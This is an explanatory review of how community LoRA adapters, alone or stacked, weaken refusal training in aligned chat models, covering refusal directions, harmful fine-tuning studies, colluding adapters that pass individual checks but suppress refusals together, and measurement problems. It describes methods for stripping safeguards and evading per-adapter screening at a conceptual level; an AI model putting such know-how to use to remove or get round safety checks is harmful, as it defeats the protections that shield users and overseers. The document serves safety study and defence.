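# How sharing and stacking community LoRA adapters affects the safety of aligned language models

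## How LoRA adapters work and how people share and combine them

A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter is a small file of changes to a large language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model writes. Adapters give a model a new skill or style. People train them so that a model can turn questions into database queries, answer in French or write like Shakespeare. Many upload their adapters to an adapter hub, a public site where anyone can post and download them. Hugging Face runs the best known hub. A user who wants both the Shakespeare style and better arithmetic can download two adapters and load them onto the same model.

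Most chat models that people adapt with LoRA have already been trained to refuse harmful requests. An adapter changes the weights those refusals depend on, even when its maker built it only for an unrelated task such as writing database queries. Researchers have studied how much of the refusal behavior remains after a user applies one or more adapters made by strangers.

### What refusal training adds, and how researchers measure it

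A developer first trains a model to predict the next word across a huge body of text. This pretrained model will continue almost any prompt, including a request for help with a crime. The developer then trains it further on instructions paired with good answers, and on people's judgments about which of two answers is better. Some of this material concerns harmful requests, where the good answer is a refusal. The finished model, which often has "Instruct" or "It" in its name, answers ordinary requests and declines harmful ones.

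This tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as the model's other behavior, so a downloaded model has no separate safety part that a user could leave alone while changing the rest. Filters that a company runs around its hosted product are not included in the download.

The base model is the complete model that an adapter loads onto. In work on adapter safety, the term usually means the model after refusal training with no adapter added, though elsewhere in machine learning it often means the pretrained model before that training.

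To measure refusals, a researcher sends the model a fixed list of harmful requests and counts how many it answers instead of refusing. The share it answers is the harmful compliance rate. Many papers call this the attack success rate, even when the requests are in plain words with no attack prompt. Reading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so most researchers use a safety judge, a model that labels another model's answers as safe or unsafe.

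A model's measured harmful compliance rate depends on both the list of requests and the judge that labels the answers. *Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) tested three open-weight models on two standard lists, AdvBench and the harder HarmBench, before adding any adapter. No model scored above 1.8% on AdvBench. On HarmBench, Llama Guard 3 labeled 26.4% of the answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct unsafe, while HarmBench's own classifier put the figure at 5.6%. A harmful compliance rate of 25% therefore means little unless it is compared with the base model's rate on the same requests, scored by the same judge.

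A model that refuses every request would never comply with a harmful one, but it would be useless. Researchers therefore also report the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Ding measured this rate on everyday instructions by searching responses for refusal phrases and by using a small model trained to recognize refusals. The three base models refused between 0.7% and 2.4% of these instructions.

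### The formula and the size of an adapter

Each layer of a language model multiplies its input, a list of k numbers, by a weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every entry of W₀, and the result is a second model as large as the first. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze W₀ and trained two thin matrices beside it: A, with r rows and k columns, and B, with d rows and r columns. Their product, times a constant, is the weight change:

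ΔW = (α/r) BA

The layer then computes W₀x + ΔWx in place of W₀x. Matrix A turns the k input numbers into r numbers, where r is the rank. B turns those r numbers into a correction of d numbers, which the layer adds to its usual output. With r = 16, every correction the layer can make is a weighted sum of the 16 columns of B.

Hu and colleagues started A with random values and B with zeros, so BA is initially zero and training begins from exactly the base model's behavior. LoRA multiplies BA by α/r, where α is a constant. A common example setting, r = 8 and α = 32, multiplies BA by 4, while r = 32 and α = 32 leaves it unchanged. A later variant, rank-stabilized LoRA, divides α by the square root of r instead, which would raise the factor of 4 to about 11.3 for the same matrices. Anyone who loads an adapter therefore needs its settings as well as its weights.

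A 4096 by 4096 weight matrix, a typical size for a layer in a model of about eight billion weights, holds 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter for it has 4096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers in B and the same number in A, for a total of 131,072, or 0.78% of the original. The smaller count reduces storage, training memory and training time. The adapter can still change all 16.8 million weights at once, because the product BA is also a 4096 by 4096 matrix. The rank limits how many independent directions the change can have.

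Over a whole model the share falls further, because most adapters leave many layers alone. Ding used rank 32 on the attention layers, the parts of the model that relate words to one another, and each adapter for Llama 3 8B came to 27.3 million numbers, 0.34% of the model's total. Hu and colleagues used rank 4 on two of the four attention matrices per layer in GPT-3, a model of 175 billion weights, which cut the file to store for each adapted version from 350 GB to 35 MB. One hundred adapted versions sharing one copy of GPT-3 would take about 354 GB, against 35 TB for one hundred full copies. Their method rests on the hypothesis that the change a model needs for a new task has a low "intrinsic rank", and in their GPT-3 tests a rank of one or two could be enough.

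An adapter can also include changes that are not low-rank. A setting in Hugging Face's software lets the person training it retrain chosen layers in full and save them with the two small matrices.

### From training to loading

To train an adapter, someone picks a base model and a dataset. The training software updates A and B and leaves the base weights frozen, so its checkpoints contain no copy of the base model. Hugging Face's adapter library, PEFT, saves three files, according to the company's *PEFT checkpoint format*. One holds the trained weights, adapter_config.json holds the settings, and a README describes the adapter to the public but isn't needed for loading. The weights file is usually in the safetensors format; an older alternative uses Python's pickle, which has known security weaknesses.

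One more command uploads the files to the hub. They can be small. In an example from Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation*, a LoRA adapter's weights take up 6.3 MB, for a model with 350 million weights.

The configuration file links an adapter to its base model. It has one field for the base model's name and another for the revision, meaning the exact version. Hugging Face recommends that publishers fill in the name but requires only the type of adapter and the layers to which it applies. In Hugging Face's sample LoRA file, the revision is empty and no entry holds a checksum of the base weights. At best, a downloader gets the name of a model, which doesn't prove which weights the trainer used.

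Users can load an adapter in two ways. As Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* explains, the user can give the software the adapter's name, and the software reads the base-model field, fetches that model and applies the adapter to it. The user can also attach the adapter to a model already in memory. In that case the user chooses the base, and the addition W₀ + ΔW can be computed whenever the matrix shapes match. The pretrained and instruction-trained versions of a model generally have identical shapes, so an adapter trained on one will fit the other. Using an adapter on a model or version other than the one it was trained on is called base-model mismatch. Nobody trained that combination, and its refusals may differ from those of either model.

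vLLM, an open-source program that many organizations use to run language models, is similarly permissive. Its older command format takes only a name and a path for each adapter, not its base model, according to vLLM's *LoRA Adapters*. For models that split a layer into many "experts", an optional setting lets one server hold adapters saved in two different layouts. The operator must then state the layout of each adapter. vLLM does not check this, and a wrong entry produces garbage output with no error message. The developers also warn against loading adapters into a running server in production, unless the environment is isolated and fully trusted.

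None of these loading steps tests whether the assembled model still refuses harmful requests. Researchers have used audits to study what the hubs themselves check.

### One adapter per request

Organizations often keep many adapters available alongside one copy of the base model. Anyscale, whose software runs models on clusters of machines, calls this Multi-LoRA. The server picks an adapter according to the user, the task or the context. In vLLM, a user selects an adapter by putting its name where the model's name would normally go in a request. Requests for different adapters can run at the same time. Hugging Face's *LoRA* guide shows a batch of nine sentences in which three English ones go to the plain base model, three French ones to a French adapter and three German ones to a German adapter.

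Each request, though, uses the weights W₀ + ΔW for only one adapter, so the French adapter has no effect on the German sentences. A stack is two or more adapters active on the same base model at the same time, so a server that applies one adapter per request is not running a stack, however many adapters it holds. People use terms like "multi-LoRA" and "multiple adapters" for both arrangements. Safety results about stacks do not carry over to a server that applies one adapter per request, and a good safety record on such a server is not evidence that stacks are safe.

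### Several adapters as a weighted sum

To use several adapters at once, the software adds their weight changes, each with its own weight:

W = W₀ + w₁ΔW₁ + w₂ΔW₂ + …

Ding used the simplest case, two adapters that each have a weight of one. Users can also give adapters lower weights, as in the Hugging Face guide, which mixes one adapter at 0.7 with another at 0.3.

The software does not always compute that sum exactly, so the method matters to anyone testing the result. Hugging Face's *🤗 PEFT welcomes new merging methods* describes several methods. Concatenation places the B matrices side by side and the A matrices one above the other. The combined adapter behaves exactly as if all the original adapters were active with their chosen weights. Its rank is the sum of theirs, so two rank-16 adapters make one of rank 32, and the file grows with each adapter added.

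The option named "linear" adds the A matrices to one another and the B matrices to one another, and only then multiplies. With both weights at one and the scaling constant left out, the product is

(B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁

The last two terms combine one adapter's B with the other's A, and they appear in neither adapter alone nor in the plain sum. The 0.7 and 0.3 example uses this option, so copying it does not produce the weighted sum of the two weight changes. Another method computes the true sum, then compresses it to a chosen rank, by default the highest among the adapters, and discards whatever that rank can't represent. Others, such as TIES and DARE, discard part of each adapter's change before adding. The company advises starting with concatenation, but two people who combine the same two adapters by different methods may still be running different models.

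### Several adapters merged for good

The remaining option is to merge the changes into the base weights and save the result as an ordinary model. Hu and colleagues presented this as an advantage of LoRA, since a merged layer does one multiplication instead of several and runs as fast as the original. They also noted that anyone who keeps the matrices can reverse the merge by subtracting BA to recover W₀. People often publish only the merged model, which is as large as the base model. According to Hugging Face, people who use a merged model lose, among other things, the ability to unmerge the weights or switch an adapter off. They also learn which adapters went in only if the publisher says so.

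Merging has a wider use than adapters. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, survey methods that combine whole fine-tuned models into one, which then costs no more to run than any of its parts. They trace the success of these methods mostly to a shared starting point. Models that grew from the same pretrained weights stay close together, and a point between them tends to perform well too. For an average of two models, θ₁ and θ₂, they give a bound:

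loss(average) − ½(loss(θ₁) + loss(θ₂)) ≤ (L/8) ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

L limits how sharply the loss, the error that training reduces, can curve. The closer the two models are, the less averaging them can raise the loss. This helps explain why merging adapters from unrelated developers can produce a working model. The bound is less reassuring about safety because it covers only the loss being measured. If that loss comes from arithmetic problems, the bound doesn't limit how the merged model responds to a harmful request.

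If the software adds the full weight changes, merging a stack of adapters into the model computes the same thing as keeping them active in memory, apart from rounding. Refusal test results for one setup therefore also apply to the other.

### What the evidence has to settle

A benign adapter, meaning one trained on ordinary data by someone with no intent to weaken the model's safeguards, may still weaken its refusals. The test compares how often the base model complies with harmful requests with and without the adapter. If it complies more often with the adapter, then a hub is a source of risk even when all its contributors are honest.

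Testing whether stacking itself adds risk requires comparing the stack with each of its adapters, not only with the base model. Suppose the base model answers 5% of harmful requests, one adapter raises that to 15%, another leaves it at 5%, and the two together give 15%. The stack is less safe than the base model, but the first adapter alone accounts for the increase. If the two together gave 40%, stacking would have added risk.

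A hub can test each adapter by itself for safety problems when someone uploads it. Testing a stack means running the base model with all the chosen adapters active, which only someone who knows the combination can do. Per-adapter tests could in principle find any harm that comes from a single adapter, but if some harm appears only in combination, every adapter in an unsafe stack can pass.

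## Why small weight changes can weaken refusals

A rank-16 adapter can change a weight matrix in at most 16 independent directions, out of thousands. That may still be enough to disturb refusals, because researchers have found that refusals in chat models depend heavily on a few patterns in the activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt. If refusals depended evenly on most of the model's weights, a small change made for another purpose would probably leave them intact.

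### The refusal direction

A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word), and each layer adds its output to those numbers. A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction in that space is a weighted mixture of the numbers, and a point's distance along the direction is a single score.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found a direction that controls refusals in each of 13 open chat models, which ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion weights. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model, averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. They repeated this at every layer and at several token positions, then kept the difference that best controlled refusals in further tests.

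When they erased this direction from a model's activations, the model answered harmful requests that it normally refused. When they added it, the model refused harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list three benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) later repeated the erasure on other models in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 92–99% to 2–6%, while erasing a random direction changed nothing.

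Arditi and colleagues also got the same effect by editing the weights once, with no intervention while the model runs. Their edit to each matrix has rank one, the lowest rank an adapter can have. On HarmBench, it raised Qwen 7B's harmful compliance rate from 7.0% to 79.2%. Llama 2 7B's rate rose from 0% to 22.6% with its default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and reached 79.9% without it. These results show that low rank doesn't prevent an edit from weakening refusals, but they don't prove that a typical adapter could do as much, because the edit covers more of the model than most adapters do.

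The edited models were otherwise almost unchanged. Llama 3 70B's score went from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and from 91.2% to 90.8% on math word problems. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, fell consistently across models, though only from 61.8% to 59.5% for Llama 3 70B. Someone using an edited model for ordinary work would have little reason to suspect that its refusals were gone.

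Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof. Their method for finding the direction relies on several rules of thumb, and they don't know what the direction represents. It could be "harm" or "danger" as easily as refusal.

### More than one direction

Later work found that one direction is too simple an account. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimization in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They found whole cones of them. A cone here is the set of all sums

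λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least zero and not all of them zero,

where the b's are perpendicular directions. Any direction in the cone controls refusals. An adapter could therefore leave one refusal direction alone and still disturb another.

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 sets of prompts, which included hate speech, questions with missing information and requests beyond the model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the typical similarity between two of these directions was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Adding any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Erasing the safety direction removed most refusals of harmful requests but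 left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% on the sets unrelated to safety. The original finding therefore holds up fairly well for harmful requests, but a test that counted all refusals together could miss a loss of safety refusals.

There is also evidence that recognizing harm and refusing are separate. According to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), Zhao and colleagues (2025) extracted one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal, and found that some attack prompts suppressed refusal while the activations still marked the request as harmful.

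### Where the damage falls in the network

*RefusalGuard* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) tracked how closely Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's activations on harmful prompts lined up with its original refusal directions during fine-tuning. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, this alignment fell from 0.91 to 0.63 by the last checkpoint, and the harmful compliance rate rose from 7% to 41%. The share of the training update that fell along the refusal directions grew from 12% to 46%. The activations also became lopsided, with the strongest of four refusal directions accounting for 53% of the total after fine-tuning, up from an average of 31% in the original model.

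Alignment ended lowest in the middle of the network, at 0.63 in layer 16, compared with 0.71 in layer 8 and 0.69 in layer 24. These figures come from ReFT, which trains edits to the activations and leaves the weights unchanged, so they are indirect evidence about LoRA. Asif and Amiri's LoRA runs showed the same general decline. After LoRA training on ten harmful examples, the model's harmful compliance rate was between 69% and 75% on three lists of requests.

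When Asif and Amiri penalized movement along the refusal directions during training, compliance ended at 12% instead of 41%. This suggests that the movement is at least part of the cause of compliance, not just correlated with it.

Lee and colleagues tested more directly where in the model fine-tuning weakens refusals. They trained rank-16 adapters on between 5 and 100 harmful examples for six chat models, and counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a recognizable refusal phrase and read fluently. Five examples were enough to cut refusals in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from above 90% to between 0% and 5%. They then ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same text, replaced the fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with the original's, and let the fine-tuned model continue from there.

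With 100 harmful examples, the replacement restored at most 5% of refusals at layer 12 of Llama's 32 layers, 77% to 91% at layer 15, and at least 90% at layer 18. The other five models showed a similar jump, at depths ranging from just under halfway through the network in Tulu 3 8B to about four-fifths of the way in Yi 1.5 9B.

To protect the layers that result seems to identify, Lee and colleagues froze layers 0 to 17 of Llama and retrained the harmful adapter on the rest. Refusals still fell to between 0% and 1%, and the step moved up to layers 27 and 28. Freezing each of the other five models up to its own step did not preserve refusals either. For some of the models, Llama Guard 3 labeled fewer answers unsafe when the layers were frozen. For OLMo 2 13B, it labeled 23% to 63% of answers unsafe with freezing, against 89% to 95% without. Many of the answers it did not label unsafe restated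 the request and commented on it without using a refusal phrase.

An adapter that leaves the middle layers untouched can still remove refusals through the layers above them, so checking only the middle layers is not enough. Freezing the middle layers did help when there was little harmful data. With only five harmful examples, Llama with its middle layers frozen still refused 91% to 96% of harmful requests.

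The damage was often concentrated in a small part of the weight change. Any weight change can be split into independent parts ranked by size, called singular directions. When Lee and colleagues removed the two largest from adapters they had trained briefly on the attention layers, refusals returned to between 76% and 100% on four models. Removing two random directions never brought refusals above 26%, though this also removed less of the change. After longer training on more of Llama's matrices, removing the two largest recovered only about a third of the original refusals.

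The total size of the weight change was a poor guide to harm. Lee and colleagues trained one adapter to withstand this repair. By average norm, it changed Llama's weights a little over a third as much as an ordinary harmful adapter did, but its refusal rate was still at most 2%.

A single missing direction doesn't always explain the lost refusals, either. Adding the original refusal direction back into a damaged Llama model brought its refusal rate to 37% at best, compared with 92% for the original model. But in OLMo 2 13B, a single direction accounted for at least 89% of the recovery obtained by fully replacing the activations.

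### Small losses that add up to a failure

All of these experiments changed a model with one adapter or one edit. To see how they bear on a stack, start with a single layer. Call the refusal direction u and the layer's input x. With two adapters active, the layer contributes this much to the refusal score:

u·(W₀ + ΔW₁ + ΔW₂)x = u·W₀x + u·ΔW₁x + u·ΔW₂x

For a given input, the adapters' effects on the refusal score add together. Whether the model refuses is closer to a yes-or-no outcome, so the score can fall for some time before the model's behavior visibly changes.

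As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a request has a refusal score of 1.0 on the base model, and the model refuses whenever the score is above zero. Each of three adapters lowers the score by 0.4.

| Adapters active | Refusal score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | Refuses |
| Any one | 0.6 | Refuses |
| Any two | 0.2 | Refuses |
| All three | −0.2 | Complies |

Each adapter passes the check on its own, and so does each pair. Removing any one of the three restores the refusal, so the failure can't be attributed to a single adapter. Loading all three at half weight would leave the score at 0.4, and the model would refuse. The failure also depends on all three adapters lowering the score. If the third raised it by 0.3 instead, the score would end at 0.5 and the model would refuse.

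Real test lists contain requests with a range of starting scores. The model would stop refusing a request that started at 0.3 with only one of these adapters loaded, which would give a checker an early warning. A list of blatantly harmful requests, all with high scores, would give no such warning. This is a reason to test single adapters on borderline requests and, where the software allows it, to record how close the model came to complying.

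Lee and colleagues came closest to measuring such a shift. They trained a probe on each original model and applied it unchanged to the damaged one. The probe is a simple formula that uses a model's activations to score how harmful a request looks. Across 72 combinations of model, layer and training run, it still ranked a random harmful request above a random benign one 75% to 99.5% of the time. But with its cutoff fixed, it classified no more than 60% of the prompts correctly in 49 of the 72 combinations, where guessing would get 50%. The further the scores had shifted, the less accurate these classifications were.

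We would expect this pattern if fine-tuning shifted the scores past a fixed threshold. The evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers built the probe themselves and nothing shows that the model decides whether to refuse in the same way. Safety training also seems to contribute little to the ranking, since pretrained models without it separated the same prompts almost as well.

In one of their experiments, refusals fell steeply over a narrow range. With layers 0 to 17 of Llama frozen, they trained adapters on 100 examples and varied how many were harmful. At 5% harmful, the model still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests. At 15%, it refused 8% to 14%. Each test used a single adapter, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when several adapters with a little harmful data each are combined. But it does show that 10 more harmful examples can make the difference between a model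 that looks nearly intact and one that rarely refuses.

### Changes in different layers multiply

Effects add within a layer only while the layer's input stays the same. An adapter that changes a lower layer changes the input to every layer above it. Take two layers, with one adapter changing the lower by Δ₁ and another changing the upper by Δ₂. Leaving out the nonlinear steps that a real model performs between layers, the two together compute

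(W₂ + Δ₂)(W₁ + Δ₁) = W₂W₁ + W₂Δ₁ + Δ₂W₁ + Δ₂Δ₁

Testing the first adapter alone shows the effect of W₂Δ₁, and testing the second alone shows the effect of Δ₂W₁. The last term, Δ₂Δ₁, is zero in both tests and appears only when the adapters are stacked.

A second illustration, again with invented numbers, uses single numbers in place of matrices. Let W₁ = W₂ = 1, Δ₁ = +0.5 and Δ₂ = −0.5. The base model's output is 1. With only the first adapter it is 1 × 1.5 = 1.5, and with only the second it is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Adding the two separate changes to the base output predicts 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, but the output with both adapters is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. The difference of −0.25 is the product Δ₂Δ₁.

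In that example the stack scores higher than the second adapter alone, so an interaction is not always harmful. When a layer passes on more than one number, however, the interaction can cause the entire drop in the refusal score. Suppose a layer passes on two numbers, (1, 0), and the refusal score is the first. One adapter makes the lower layer copy the first number into the second place, which gives (1, 1) and leaves the score at 1. The other makes the upper layer subtract the second number from the first. On its own it subtracts zero, so the score is again 1. Together they give 1 − 1 = 0. Neither adapter changes the score alone, so even a very sensitive check of that score on each adapter separately would miss the problem.

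The product of two small changes is much smaller than either one. If Δ₁ and Δ₂ were both 0.01, their product would be 0.0001. But if two adapters each change all 32 layers of a model, there are 992 ways to pair a change from one adapter with a change from the other in a different layer, and the resulting products may cancel or build up. Attention also multiplies the outputs of two weight matrices within the same layer, so if one adapter changes the first matrix and the other changes the second, their effects multiply there too.

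Perpendicular weight changes don't guarantee that two adapters won't interfere. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one refusal direction in a model's earlier layers can alter how strongly a perpendicular one appears in later layers. They had to search separately for directions that stay unaffected by each other's removal. Checking two adapters' weight changes for overlap therefore doesn't replace running the adapters together.

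Lee and colleagues' replacement experiment also hints that refusals may depend on which layers are altered together. Replacing the activations at layer 18 of Llama amounts to running the damaged model with its lower layers restored and its upper layers still altered. That model refused at least 90% of harmful requests, while the model with all its altered layers refused none, so the altered upper layers alone were not enough to remove refusals. The experiment cannot show whether they contribute when the lower layers are altered too, or whether the lower layers did all the harm. It also tested parts of one adapter, not two adapters by different people.

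Someone who suspects a particular stack could tell the two mechanisms apart by measuring refusal scores on the same requests for the base model, each adapter alone and the full stack. A drop close to the sum of the separate drops means small losses have added up, while a much larger drop means the adapters are interacting. Ding built colluding adapters, which look safe one at a time but suppress refusals when stacked, so adding up small losses is not the only way a stack can fail. How often ordinary adapters fail this way depends on the size and direction of the changes their training produces. Calculations of this kind cannot show how often that happens, and none of the experiments on refusal directions loaded two adapters at once.

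## Experiments with one harmless adapter

Several experiments found that training a chat model on ordinary data clearly weakens its refusals. A larger 2026 experiment found little lasting damage in most of the models it tested, and one model became safer.

### Early evidence from 2023

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 7B Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on its servers. The researchers tested the models with 330 requests for things that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the harm in each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers calculated the share of answers rated 5.

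After one pass over Alpaca, that share rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The increases were slightly smaller with Dolly, to 12.1% and 23.9%. Malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weakest categories for both models. Mixing 500 examples of safe behavior into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's share to 19.7%, still well above its starting rate, and using 1,000 examples did not lower it further.

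One hundred explicitly harmful examples took the same Llama model to 80.0%, so the damage from Alpaca was roughly a fifth as large. In these Llama runs, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned all of the model's weights without an adapter. The results show that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, but not how much a small adapter would weaken them.

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, deliberately used LoRA to remove refusals, with one GPU and less than $200. Llama 2 70B Chat refused 744 of 783 harmful requests on a list they had written, but only 5 with the adapter. A person read the model's answers to check the automatic search for refusal phrases, and the researchers reported the higher count. With the adapter, the model also refused few requests about copyright, a subject missing from the training data.

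The model's general ability didn't suffer. Its score rose from 62% to 63% on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, and from 82% to 83% on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion. Most of the later experiments address a separate question, whether an adapter weakens refusals when nobody intends it to.

### A test with four models and five datasets

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, objected that earlier studies chose their training settings more or less arbitrarily. Someone building an adapter for real use tries several settings and keeps whichever does the task best. The researchers therefore chose mostly tasks whose answers a program can check, and measured skill and safety together.

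They started from the instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 4B and Qwen 3 8B, where the last number is the approximate size in billions of weights. The five datasets were:

- Alpaca, the only one without checkable answers
- GSM8K, grade-school math problems with worked solutions
- Science10k, science questions with reasoning
- ARC, multiple-choice science questions that the model answers with one letter
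- BoolQ, true-or-false questions about a short passage

For each model and dataset, they trained four adapters, with rank 16 or 64 and changes to either two of the attention matrices in each layer or all of the model's linear layers. They trained each adapter for five epochs (full passes over the data) and tested it after every epoch, which gave 80 training runs and 400 saved adapters.

The safety test had 1,840 harmful requests from four sets. SORRY-Bench supplied 440, ten for each of 44 risk categories. BeaverTails supplied 700 from its standard test and another 500 that GPT-4o had classified as harmful in intent. The last 200 came from XSTest. For the main results, Vishnubhotla and colleagues reported the share of answers that Llama Guard 3 labeled unsafe.

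That share usually rose during the first or second epoch and then fell. After the last epoch, both 8B models were close to where they had started. Only Llama 1B had an average increase. Qwen 4B, by far the least safe of the four before training, became safer on average. Task accuracy generally kept rising until the end, so makers would probably publish the final adapters, which tended to be safer than the early ones.

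For the four tasks with checkable answers, they also reported the safety of the adapter with the best task accuracy. The table shows the share of its answers that Llama Guard labeled unsafe.

| Model | No adapter | GSM8K | Science10k | ARC | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.4% | 11.2% | 10.8% | 10.7% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 6.9% | 3.6% | 6.5% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 27.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% | 48.7% | 5.2% |
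| Qwen 3 8B | 6.8% | 7.0% | 5.7% | 35.8% | 7.1% |

Excluding ARC, the largest increase in the table is 7.7 percentage points, for Llama 1B on BoolQ. For Llama 8B on GSM8K, the increase is about 34 unsafe answers out of 1,840, while accuracy on the math problems rose from 45.9% to 68.5%. These increases in unsafe answers are modest compared with what Qi and colleagues measured three years earlier.

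### Incoherent answers and conflicting judges

The two alarming Qwen figures for ARC appear to come largely from answers with no harmful content. The models had learned to answer every question with a single letter, and they often answered harmful requests the same way. Llama Guard labeled many of these letters unsafe. It also labeled "FALSE" unsafe when a Llama 8B model with an adapter trained on BoolQ gave that reply to someone who claimed to have killed a friend and wanted to destroy the evidence. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest that Llama Guard is unreliable here because these exchanges are unlike its training data.

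They recommend reporting perplexity alongside every safety score. Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model, here the older GPT-2, and incoherent text tends to score high. Among the Qwen 4B adapters, those with higher perplexity also had more answers labeled unsafe.

The ARC result doesn't show that the adapter is safe, though. An answer of "C" is neither a refusal nor help with a crime, so the test doesn't measure whether the model would still refuse if it went back to writing sentences, as it might if someone loaded the adapter at a low weight. A multiple-choice adapter might also do harm in its own format. Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2026), who found that rewriting harmful requests as multiple-choice questions can get around refusals.

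Judges also disagreed when the answers were less likely to be garbled. For the Alpaca adapters, the researchers added a second judge, which SORRY-Bench's developers had trained to decide whether an answer fulfills the request. The share it marked as fulfilled was generally higher than the share Llama Guard marked unsafe. Both judges can be right, because a model can respond to a dangerous question with general, safe information instead of refusing. But for Llama 1B, the unsafe share fell between the first and fifth epochs while the fulfilled share rose overall, so a researcher with only one judge could have reported either that safety was recovering or that it was getting worse.

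The choice of requests could also reverse a conclusion. After GSM8K training, Llama 8B's unsafe rate was well below its original level on the SORRY-Bench requests but above it on the 500 BeaverTails requests chosen for harmful intent. The BeaverTails result deserves some weight because SORRY-Bench includes milder categories, such as unqualified medical or legal advice. However, the 500 requests were chosen using GPT-4o's classifications, and when the researchers checked 100 of these by hand, they agreed with 78.

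### Studies that found clear damage

Besides their runs on ten harmful examples, Asif and Amiri trained LoRA adapters on only harmless data. After training on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's harmful compliance rate was 36% on AdvBench, 34% on DirectHarm4 and 39% on JailbreakBench. Training on medical questions or general instructions gave nearly the same rates, between 33% and 39.5%. Gemma 2 2B complied more often after GSM8K, at 39% to 46%. On these figures, harmless training did about half as much damage as training on the harmful examples.

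The results for harmless data include no rates for the models before training. The nearest comparison is the 7% measured for Llama at the start of another training run, on an unnamed list of requests. The figures for harmless data are also hard to reconcile. The compliance and refusal rates always add up to 100%, so it seems that any answer other than a refusal counted as compliance. Yet on AdvBench, Llama complied with 36% of requests after GSM8K training, while 42% of its answers received the top harm rating or close to it.

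A comparison within the study is somewhat more reliable because both sides were scored the same way. RefusalGuard, the study's method, penalizes movement along the refusal directions. It kept compliance after GSM8K training between 3.5% and 5%, but math accuracy was 1.7 points lower. This suggests that the damage from harmless data involves the same internal changes as the damage from harmful data. The comparison is still imperfect because RefusalGuard trains edits to the activations, so it differs from LoRA in more than the penalty.

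Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, examined how much such measurements vary by chance. They trained LoRA adapters for Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B on 14,624 examples from Dolly or from Alpaca, after removing questions related to safety. They repeated each run with five random seeds, the numbers that determine the random parts of training, and tested the models after every epoch on the 440 SORRY-Bench requests.

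In every case, training substantially raised the share of requests fulfilled. The size of the increase depended partly on the random seed. After four epochs on Dolly, two Llama adapters that differed only in seed fulfilled 73% and 82% of the requests. Raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, from 0 to 0.7 made the Llama adapters slightly worse on average but had no clear effect on Mistral.

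As a control, Fraser and colleagues had Llama answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions itself, then trained it on its own answers using the same procedure. It fulfilled a far lower share of harmful requests than after training on the original answers. With the Dolly questions, that share fell below its starting level after one epoch and ended slightly above it. The training procedure alone therefore does little damage, and most of the effect comes from new content or a new style of answer.

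These results are harder to interpret because the models may not have been instruction-tuned. Fraser and colleagues say they were, but the names they give, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, are those of the pretrained releases. If they did use those, the models had little refusal training to lose. A pretrained model often fails to fulfill a request because it rambles, and training on Dolly and Alpaca would teach it to answer. Some of the increase would then come from the models getting better at following instructions. The control also fits this explanation, since a model learns little from its own answers.

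### Why the results differ

The studies disagree most about Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a LoRA adapter trained on GSM8K. Asif and Amiri measured harmful compliance of 34% to 39%, while the most accurate adapter in the 2026 study gave unsafe answers 6.9% of the time. The model and the source of the data are the same, so the difference must come from the training settings, the requests or the scoring.

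The requests probably aren't the main cause of the gap of about 30 points. Ding's tests showed that AdvBench is an easy list for an intact model. Asif and Amiri got similar rates on all three of their lists, which suggests that switching lists would not have closed the gap.

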